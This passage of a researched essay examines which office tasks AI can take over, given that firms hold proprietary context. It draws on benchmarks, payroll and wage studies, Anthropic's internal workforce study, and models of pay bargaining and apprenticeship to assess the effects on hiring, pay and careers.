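| Preparing a monthly report | Yes, with definitions | Recorded | 77% on Ye's hard database questions, with definitions | Agreed definitions and automatic checks |
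| Explaining an odd figure in it | Only if somebody mentions the cause | Unrecorded but easy to state | No score in these tests | Notes on one-off events, or an agent that knows whom to ask |
| Routine customer support | Yes | Recorded | Alibaba's assistant made staff faster, but about as many customers came back | Current product documents and access to orders |
| Exceptions to policy | Not without authority | Unrecorded precedents, decisions nobody has made | No score in these tests | Limits on what the AI may approve, and past exceptions with reasons |
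| Screening applications | Yes, with criteria | Recorded | No score in these tests | Criteria that predict good work, and legal approval |
| Judging fit with a team | No | Tacit | No score in these tests | Records of how earlier hires worked out |

Five of the ten tasks have no score, and a stranger would struggle with four of those five. This is mostly because of how people build tests. A test needs a complete brief and an answer that evaluators can agree on, and a stranger could usually do a task that has both. So we can't tell from these tests whether AI can advise clients or make exceptions.

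The existing scores also have limitations. The issues in SWE-bench Verified come from popular public projects, which models probably know better than a company's private code. The Alibaba figures describe people working with AI, so they are weaker evidence of what the AI could do alone.

Small changes in record-keeping can make a task much easier to automate. Suppose travel spending jumps by 40 percent in March. A stranger with the invoices can see that three hotel bills caused the increase, but not that the annual conference moved from May to March because the usual venue flooded. Explaining the increase looks like expert work only because the finance manager didn't spend ten seconds typing the reason into the comment field.

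Exceptions to policy depend on authority as well as information, because an outsider may have all the facts and still lack the authority to decide. Once a firm writes down a rule, for example that customers of more than five years can have a late refund of up to $500, the cases it covers become routine support. In cases nobody anticipated, someone still has to decide what the firm wants before a person or a machine can apply that decision.

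The test has a different weakness when the task is judging team fit, because insiders may not do it well. A manager may be sure that a candidate wouldn't get on with the team and be wrong, or may just prefer people with a similar background. A stranger couldn't reproduce that judgement, but the judgement might have little value. Before a firm concludes that such a task depends on valuable context, it should check whether its insiders' predictions come true.

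### Other reasons to keep a person

People also keep some tasks that don't depend on proprietary context. The law may require a licensed professional, somebody may have to answer for mistakes, the client may want to deal with a person, or nobody may have time to check the AI's work. If a newcomer with the right licence could take over a contract review, people keep that task because of the licensing requirement. If a client would accept any of the firm's advisers but not an AI, the client wants a person, and knowledge of the client's history matters little. When a client insists on one particular adviser, the reason is harder to identify, since it could be what that adviser knows or the client's trust in them.

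Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose a way for a bank to score some of these reasons separately. Their measure of what a firm would lose in tacit knowledge is

0.4 × (1 − κ) + 0.3 × IR + 0.3 × CM

where κ is how far the know-how can be written down, IR is how irreversible its loss would be, and CM is how critical the role is. All three run from 0 to 1, and a total of 0.70 or more means that the firm should keep the role. Know-how that nobody can write down contributes only 0.4, so it isn't enough without one of the other two.

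In Rodríguez Arias and colleagues' examples, a senior role that needs five years' experience and a lot of expert judgement scores 0.56, too low to protect it on these grounds. A British loan-approval role scores 0.85 for regulatory exposure, so the AI does the work under human supervision. A branch adviser scores 0.90 for the trust the bank would lose, so a person decides with AI assistance. In these two cases, regulation and trust keep people involved regardless of what the staff know. But the researchers work at Santander's AI lab, which set the weights by internal consensus, and the roles are stylised. A firm could use such scores to separate the reasons for keeping people involved, but they don't measure how common each reason is.

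Other measures combine different reasons for not automating a task into one score. *The atomic structure of work* (2026) uses an automation index in which high business risk rules out automation however capable the AI is. A task may therefore score low for reasons unrelated to missing context.

Checking is the hardest of these reasons to separate from context, because insiders are better at it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to grade an attempted solution, while contractors took 8 and agreed with each other much less. If a maintainer can do a job in five minutes, an AI attempt that takes 3.5 minutes to check saves very little, and a failed attempt wastes time. AI can't yet take over all of this checking. When the Center for AI Safety used an AI to grade RLI projects, the AI grader accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's work,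 nearly three times as much as the human evaluators did.

Several findings that seem to show that tasks depend on context could have other explanations. Firms that Anthropic interviewed moved staff to sales judgement and strategic decisions, which may have been because the AI lacked context, because someone had to take responsibility, or because clients expected a person. Experienced workers who told Anthropic that AI could do less of their work may have been thinking of what they know or of the work they have to sign off. Schaal's index links tacit knowledge to pay, but senior people also carry more responsibility and more often need a licence, which could explain the link too.

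Even detailed records of finished work can fail to show whether a task depends on context that people hold. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) compared how long 280 software projects took to accept or reject changes proposed by AI agents and by people. The variance between projects was 1.76 times as large for the agents' changes. This may be because some projects document their conventions well enough for an agent to follow, but it may also be because some have more people free to review agents' work or stricter rules about AI-written code. Decision times aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

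## What does this imply for hiring, pay and careers?

If proprietary context keeps people in office work, it should protect some workers much more than others. Those differences should appear in whom firms stop hiring and whom they pay more, so labour-market data offer another test of the argument. It helps to work out the predictions before looking at the data, because almost any pattern is easy to explain afterwards.

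### Who should lose work first?

AI should cut hiring before it causes layoffs. A firm that dismisses an account executive loses what the executive knew about clients but never recorded, whereas leaving a vacancy open loses no such knowledge. Outside contractors should be in an even weaker position, because the firm has already had to write down much of what they need to know. The companies that Anthropic interviewed for *Working with AI* roughly followed this order, with most hiring less, some dropping contractors and very few laying off staff.

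Among a firm's own workers, the youngest should lose the most. Graduates arrive with textbook knowledge, which AI models can also supply, and have had little time to learn about the firm. The extra pay that experience brings should rise in jobs where people learn things that nobody has written down. It should rise less, or fall, in jobs where they mostly learn what is in the manual.

Simpler theories predict much the same. A firm that wants to shrink for any reason usually starts with vacancies and contracts, because they cost less to cut than staff. Juniors would also lose out if AI needed no private information but lacked the general skill of experienced people.

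Only the context argument predicts that tenure, the time a worker has spent at their current firm, should protect them from AI. For example, two account executives of the same age might both have worked in sales for 15 years, one entirely at the firm and the other joining it last month. AI should threaten the newcomer more if proprietary context is what counts, but the two should be equally safe if general experience is. Most of the available data record workers' ages and occupations, which don't distinguish these two.

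### Why scarce context need not raise pay

An employee can earn little extra for rare knowledge that the firm badly needs, because other employers won't bid up pay for knowledge they can't use. Becker argued that the firm and the worker share both the cost of firm-specific training and the return on it, since each loses something if the other ends the employment.

How they split the return is a matter of bargaining. Adding the worker's best outside offer to Cullen and colleagues' formula gives

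pay = w₀ + γ × (V − w₀ − F)

where V is what the worker produces at this firm, w₀ is what the worker could earn elsewhere, F is the profit the firm would make from the job without this worker, and γ is the worker's share of what is left. The table uses invented figures for an account executive who bargains as an equal, so γ is one half.

| | V | w₀ | F | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $150,000 | $90,000 | $0 | $120,000 |
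| Sales skill becomes worth $20,000 more at every firm | $170,000 | $110,000 | $0 | $140,000 |
| Knowledge of this client becomes worth $20,000 more | $170,000 | $90,000 | $0 | $130,000 |
| The firm records that knowledge | $150,000 | $90,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |

The executive gets the whole gain when a general skill becomes more valuable, because rivals would pay for it too, but only half the gain when firm-specific knowledge does. In the last row, the firm has recorded enough of that knowledge that a replacement, human or AI, would bring it $40,000 of profit. The executive's pay therefore falls by $20,000, even though the executive is as productive as before.

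Recording can also make the executive better at the job, for instance by bringing in what colleagues know about the same client. It would have to add $40,000 a year to what the executive produces to restore the original $120,000. Knowledge of a client is also partly portable, so an executive whom a rival wants to poach has a higher w₀, as long as confidentiality duties let the executive use that knowledge at the rival firm.

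Recording what they know can weaken workers' position, and employers can compensate them with shares in the company. Anthropic recommended this to technology employers in an October 2026 study of its own workforce. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), the study describes AI adoption that is good for workers as hard to imagine unless they hold a financial stake in it. However, shares are worth more to staff at a firm whose value is rising fast than at a trucking company.

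### Young workers in the payroll data

The best-known evidence on hiring comes from the payroll company ADP, which runs payroll for about one in six American workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used its records to follow employment by age and occupation. They sorted occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, meaning roughly how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

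Their August 2026 revision, summarized in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, covers November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026. Over that time, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, and there would have been 110 if those jobs had grown as fast as the others. The shortfall is 19 percent, up from 15 percent in July 2025. About half of it comes from lost jobs and the rest from growth that didn't happen.

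Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the gap among young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring, with little sign that more of them are leaving or losing their jobs. Both findings fit the predictions. The losses are also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers, in occupations where people mostly use AI as an aid.

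The revision adds a comparison between codified and tacit knowledge. Employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely heavily on knowledge from courses, textbooks and written procedures. It rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely more on knowledge gained through practice and mentoring. For employment, this supports the third prediction. But much tacit knowledge, such as a feel for negotiation, is portable, and the payroll data would look the same if only portable tacit knowledge mattered.

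Other changes after 2022 were also related to workers' age and exposure to AI. The most obvious is the rise in interest rates, which hit software companies that had relied on cheap financing, and programming is among the occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they adjust for exposure to interest rates and remote work. The gap also kept growing well after rates had peaked.

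Another explanation is that firms hired too many young people during the pandemic and then cut back. According to Big Think's interview with Brynjolfsson, researchers were still trying to separate this effect from AI's. The revised study provides some evidence that over-hiring is not the full explanation. By November 2022, young workers in exposed occupations had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others, so the later fall took them below it.

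The timing still makes it hard to attribute these trends to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Guardian article, a paper by Morgan Frank of Case Western Reserve University shows that conditions in exposed job markets worsened before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that some of the trends they see began before generative AI was widely used. They also report that the gap shrinks when they account for education. Exposed jobs tend to go to graduates, so anything else that hurt recent graduates' job prospects would look partly like an effect of AI.

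Their sample may also exaggerate the gap, which is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. When they adjust for changes in each firm's overall hiring, the results point the same way but depend more on how they set up the calculation. They call the findings descriptive and don't claim to have measured what AI caused.

Other studies have found similar declines. A study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, cited by the lab where Brynjolfsson and colleagues work (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), finds falling junior employment. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found that established firms posted fewer openings and moved their postings away from exposed occupations. Its follow-up work suggests that this hurt recent graduates of Texas universities and led current students to change what they study.

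### Why the total barely moves

An occupation can have far fewer young workers than it otherwise would and still be almost the same size. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 make up 8 percent of an occupation. If their numbers are 19 percent lower than they would have been, the occupation is only about 1.5 percent smaller, a difference that ordinary fluctuations in employment could easily hide.

Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, reviewed 18 months of the company's economic research in July 2026 and saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market, Fortune reports. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. Anthropic's chief executive, by contrast, had been warning of lasting job losses.

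In an earlier paper, McCrory and Maxim Massenkoff measured exposure to AI by what people actually use Claude for. By one theoretical measure, according to Anthropic's account of the paper, a language model could help with 94 percent of tasks in computing and mathematics and 90 percent in office and administrative work, but actual use covers much less. Even with the new measure, they found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations, and only tentative evidence that hiring of people aged 22 to 25 had slowed, according to TechInformed.

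In a June 2026 note, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that Johnston and Makridis, using American data up to 2024, found that sectors more exposed to AI gained jobs. Tucker, by contrast, compared industries within states and found that exposed ones hired fewer early-career workers right after ChatGPT came out, although some of that trend may have started earlier. Both findings could be right if exposed firms grew by hiring experienced people.

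AI could shift hiring towards senior staff without replacing any juniors. Gans has suggested that AI may simply make senior staff more productive, so firms would keep hiring them but have no new reason to hire juniors. According to the context argument, seniors gain because they can give an agent the context it lacks.

### Does experience pay more?

Scott Davis, an economist at the Dallas Fed, has tested the prediction about pay most directly, in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*. He starts from the idea that AI can replace textbook knowledge but complements knowledge from experience. If AI only replaced people, both jobs and wages should fall in the industries it affects most.

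According to a summary of Davis's article, employment in computer systems design fell by about 5 percent between autumn 2022 and the time of the study, while average weekly pay rose 16.7 percent, compared with 7.5 percent nationally. In the most exposed tenth of industries, employment fell by about 1 percent and pay rose 8.5 percent, close to the national figure.

Average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise, because a firm that stops hiring juniors has fewer low-paid staff. This effect is probably too small to explain why pay in computer systems design grew about nine percentage points more than the national average. If a firm with 20 juniors on $60,000 and 80 seniors on $100,000 lost five juniors, its average pay would rise by less than 2 percent. A boom in demand for people who can build AI systems seems a more serious rival explanation, and it has nothing to do with proprietary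 context.

Davis also compared entry-level and experienced pay in 205 occupations. In the median occupation, experienced workers earn about 40 percent more. Davis concludes, in a line quoted by Fortune, that "returns on job experience are increasing in AI-exposed occupations". We would expect this if the context argument were right, but also if experience mattered for reasons unrelated to a particular firm.

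The premium is a ratio, so it can also rise because beginners earn less. If entry-level pay is $50,000 and experienced pay is $70,000, the premium is 40 percent. If entry-level pay falls to $46,000, the premium rises to 52 percent, even though experienced pay hasn't changed.

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, found evidence that something like this may be happening. They compared occupations near the bottom of the exposure ranking (the 10th percentile) with those near the top (the 90th). In official wage statistics, the more exposed occupations had a wage decline of 4.9 percent and no detectable change in employment. In data on job postings and individual careers, advertised pay was 8.7 percent lower and starting pay was 10.8 percent lower.

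These results are hard to reconcile with the payroll study, which found a change in employment but little change in base pay. The studies cover different people, which could explain part of the difference. A fall in employment only among people under 26 would be hard to detect in data on whole occupations. Lower starting pay would take years to show up in payroll data, because most employees signed their contracts earlier. But neither point explains why the official statistics show lower wages across the board.

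Azar and colleagues also found that exposed workers change jobs significantly less often. The context argument could explain this, because people whose value lies in what they know about one firm have little to gain by leaving it. But other explanations are possible. If firms advertise fewer jobs at lower pay, for example, people will stay where they are whatever they know. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to compare the pay of long-serving staff with that of equally experienced newcomers in the same job, before and after the firm adopted AI.

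### Fewer juniors at Anthropic

Anthropic's study of its own workforce is the closest look so far at one firm that uses agents for nearly everything. Wilmers and colleagues combined employment records, AI logs, calendars, surveys and interviews with 17 employees. Juniors fell from 27 percent of new technical hires in early 2025 to 9 percent in mid-2026, and from 21 to 14 percent of all technical staff. Outside technical departments, they made up about a quarter of hires and staff throughout, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

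The junior share could have fallen without the company hiring fewer juniors, because the company roughly tripled in size in a year. If a firm hires 27 juniors out of 100 people one year and 27 out of 300 the next, the junior share drops from 27 to 9 percent. But there is other evidence that managers changed their minds. Engineering and research teams gave lower priority to junior hires in April 2026, and about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said they had hired less because of AI.

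Engineers also added much more code after they took up agents, according to Wilmers and colleagues, who compared 192 adopters with 74 non-adopters and followed each person over time. The agents' code was no more likely than human code to need deleting or reversing. But engineers chose when to start using agents, and some may have started because they were about to write a lot of code, so the agents may not have caused all of the increase.

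According to the study, human attention is the new limit. By August, agents that employees had started themselves were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80 percent of the elapsed time in sessions was spent waiting for a person to respond. According to Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, reading everything at 250 words a minute would take each engineer or researcher 424 hours a week, far more than the 168 hours in a week.

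Some of that waiting is surely for context, as when an agent needs a person to tell it which of two customers matters more. At other times the agent has finished and is waiting for its next job, or it needs approval, which it would have to wait for even if it had every fact in the company. The study's figures don't separate these cases.

Employees also spend more of their time organizing the agents' work. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the share of AI sessions devoted to this rose from 10 to 22 percent, and that the number of guides staff had written for agents grew from a few hundred to 8,500. These employees are supplying knowledge to the agents on a large scale, and most of them stand to gain if the company does well.

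### Judgement instead of expertise

Wilmers and colleagues also used software to count the qualities interviewers mentioned in their assessments of several thousand people hired since 2024. Autonomy and judgement came up more often relative to technical domain expertise and the ability to carry out a design. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, similarly said the company now hires more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", in an interview quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*.

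The decline of domain expertise is unsurprising if models have learned what is in the textbooks. The preference for seniors is harder to explain by context, because a senior engineer from another company knows no more about Anthropic's proprietary context on the first day than a graduate does. If managers still prefer the senior engineer, they must value the judgement that person brought along. That judgement is tacit but not proprietary, and other firms will pay for it.

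In the bargaining formula, portable judgement raises w₀, so the worker keeps most of its value but gets only a share of the value of knowing one particular firm. A long career at one company also gives less protection than the context argument suggests, since an outsider with good judgement could take over once briefed.

The two ideas are partly compatible. Good judgement may include knowing what one hasn't been told, which would help senior hires ask the right questions and learn a new firm's context faster, even if they start with none. The study didn't test this, and the assessments are only a rough guide because interviewers tend to write about whatever the company asks them to look for.

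Other findings fit the context argument better. Employees who had been at Anthropic for at least a year were 50 percent more likely to change departments in a given month of 2026 than in 2025. For instance, a team that had written short texts for the company's website moved to writing prompts and tests for Claude after AI took over the copywriting. Zhou describes a salesperson who used AI to build a business dashboard in three or four hours, which would once have taken engineers several days. In both cases, people kept their knowledge of the company, and AI supplied skills they lacked. However, Anthropic is growing so fast that it has many new posts to fill and would be moving people around even without AI.

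Anthropic's rapid growth also makes it a bad place to study the value of long service. If its headcount tripled in a year, at least two-thirds of its staff have been there for less than a year, so hardly anyone has the decade of knowledge that protects the account executive in the argument.

Outside researchers have been sceptical of the study for other reasons. It came out when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, told the Guardian that it reads like the work of a company seeking investors and that nobody independent had checked it. According to Bot Mutiny, some AI researchers see it as an attempt to raise the company's valuation. PyTorchKR notes that outsiders can't reproduce the figures because they were published as totals and averages without the underlying data. Firms may also credit AI for cuts they would have made anyway,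 though I would give that point less weight here because Anthropic was expanding.

### Where will the next experts come from?

Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called Anthropic's approach to junior hiring "shortsighted". Hochstein shares this worry because senior engineers start out as junior ones. Early signs of the problem appeared at Anthropic in 2025, when a senior engineer said that junior colleagues came with questions less often, although AI could answer them faster and better. Deseret News (2025) saw this as a threat to apprenticeship.

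A firm could reasonably reply that it can hire experts trained elsewhere. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models what happens when every firm can rely on doing this. People in the model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Experts differ in skill, and much of that skill is tacit, so a novice can acquire it only by working beside the expert. Each project needs one expert and several novices, who do the routine tasks that machines can't.

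A small invented example shows the main result. There are eight novices and four experts, with skills of 10, 8, 6 and 4, and each project needs four novices:

1. The two best experts take four novices each. The other two experts find no one to hire and produce nothing.
2. Each novice ends up as skilled as the expert who taught them, so the next generation's average skill is 9.
3. A machine now takes over half the routine work, and each project needs only two novices.
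4. All four experts can run a project, so the economy produces more at once.
5. Only two novices learn from each expert, and the next generation's average skill is 7.

Every novice in this example still has a job. The damage comes from who teaches them, so employment figures alone would not show it. Ide notes that early reports of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them would fit this pattern, but the reports are anecdotal, and no one has yet tracked whom displaced juniors end up working for.

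In a perfect market, novices would pay to work beside the best expert, because it raises their earnings later. But novices can't borrow against the tacit knowledge they would gain, because a bank can't repossess it, and their wages can't go below zero. They can offer the expert only their work, which AI has made less valuable. The best experts therefore take on fewer novices than would be good for everyone in the long run.

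Automation can also raise the average. If it frees enough of the best expert's time to run three projects at once, six novices learn from the best expert and two from the second best, and the average rises to 9.5. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI points more towards the harmful case. A possible reason is that Anthropic's experts now spend much of their time answering agents, according to the company's figures on attention.

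Ide's model concerns skills that people take with them when they change jobs. A firm has more reason to train a successor in proprietary context, because it keeps most of the benefit. If no junior employee has sat in on a client's meetings for ten years, the firm itself suffers when the account executive retires. But the firm will pay for that training only if it expects to need a person for long enough. In the earlier example, the firm spread the $30,000 cost of bringing in an account executive over five years. If it expects an AI to take over the job in two, the yearly cost rises from $6,000 to $15,000, and it may prefer to get by with the staff it has. Junior hiring could therefore fall long before AI can do the work, just because managers expect that AI will eventually do it.

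### Who gains depends on what AI takes over

Law firms save their best lawyers' time by having associates handle routine problems and pass hard ones to partners. Ide and Eduard Talamàs have studied how AI changes such hierarchies, and IESE Insight's *How to understand AI's potential impact on knowledge jobs* explains their results. They distinguish AI that needs a person's help from autonomous AI that can do the job alone.

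If autonomous AI is about as good as an average associate, its effect is like that of a sudden influx of new associates. Associates' pay falls, demand for partners rises, and the best associates become partners. If AI is good enough to do a partner's work, some partners have to go back to routine work, while the least knowledgeable staff gain from better and cheaper help. The most knowledgeable people gain in both cases. People with less expertise than the AI provides become redundant only if computing power is so plentiful that AI can be used on every problem.

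Summarizing this research, Ide (2026) adds that AI that can't act alone mostly helps the least knowledgeable workers, which matches the results from customer support. Anthropic, whose agents are much closer to autonomous, wants senior people.

The model ranks everyone, including the AI, on a single scale of knowledge that leaves out proprietary context. A junior associate who was at last week's dinner with the client may know something that neither the partner nor the AI does, even though both are far better lawyers. Someone near the bottom of the hierarchy can therefore be in a strong position until somebody writes the context down.

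In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson find that when automation removed the easier tasks from an occupation over the past four decades, wages rose and employment fell, because the remaining work needed more expertise and fewer people could do it. When automation removed the expert tasks, wages fell and employment grew. This suggests that an account executive who no longer has to schedule meetings and type up notes should earn more, though fewer people would qualify for the job.

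The outcome is different if AI takes over the strategy, pricing and drafting, and a person stays only to tell it what the client said at lunch. The job still depends on proprietary context, but it no longer takes an expert, so an assistant who attended the lunch could do it for much less money. A firm that still needs a person for context may not need the same person or pay the same wage.

Lukas Freund and co-author Mann have estimated the effect of one such change. According to the Minneapolis Fed, they project that if AI completely took over processing and analyzing records, average wages would rise in occupations that do a lot of this work, such as financial analysis. People in those jobs would spend the freed time on other tasks, including dealing with customers. An analyst who is good with records but bad with customers could still lose out.

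### If context stays expensive, or becomes cheap

The effect on hiring, pay and careers depends a good deal on context cost. The table compares a future where it stays high with one where it falls, assuming AI's general abilities keep improving in both.

| | Context cost stays high | Context cost falls |
|---|---|---|
| Long-serving staff | Hard to replace, but with little to offer other employers | Easier to replace, by AI or by a newcomer |
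| Juniors | Firms need a few as successors | They learn the firm's ways quickly, but so does AI |
| Contractors | Useful mainly for work that is easy to brief | Could take on more, where AI can't |
| Pay | Rises with context, by only part of its value | Depends more on portable judgement and on who owns the AI |
| Changing jobs | Costly, because people leave their context behind | Easier, if there are jobs to move to |

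Insiders do better in the first future, but their position isn't comfortable. They would spend more of their day answering agents' questions, and their employer would know that most of their knowledge is of no use to other firms. If the firm had hired almost no juniors for ten years, only a few people of similar age would have its context, and it would have to rebuild their knowledge at great expense when they retired.

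In the second future, newcomers catch up with insiders, much as new customer-support workers did in *Generative AI at Work*. If firms still needed people for the rest of the job, easy access to context would help young workers, because years of service would count for less. But the same records that help a graduate get started also help an AI agent, which costs less. So whether juniors gain depends on whether the job includes other work that AI can't do.

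AI could affect tasks differently, even within the same office. A firm might soon have a good record of every order and support call, while only the account executive knows what a client's new finance chief wants. The account executive's job would then shrink to the work that depends on unrecorded knowledge, and their pay would depend on how useful they would be to rival firms.
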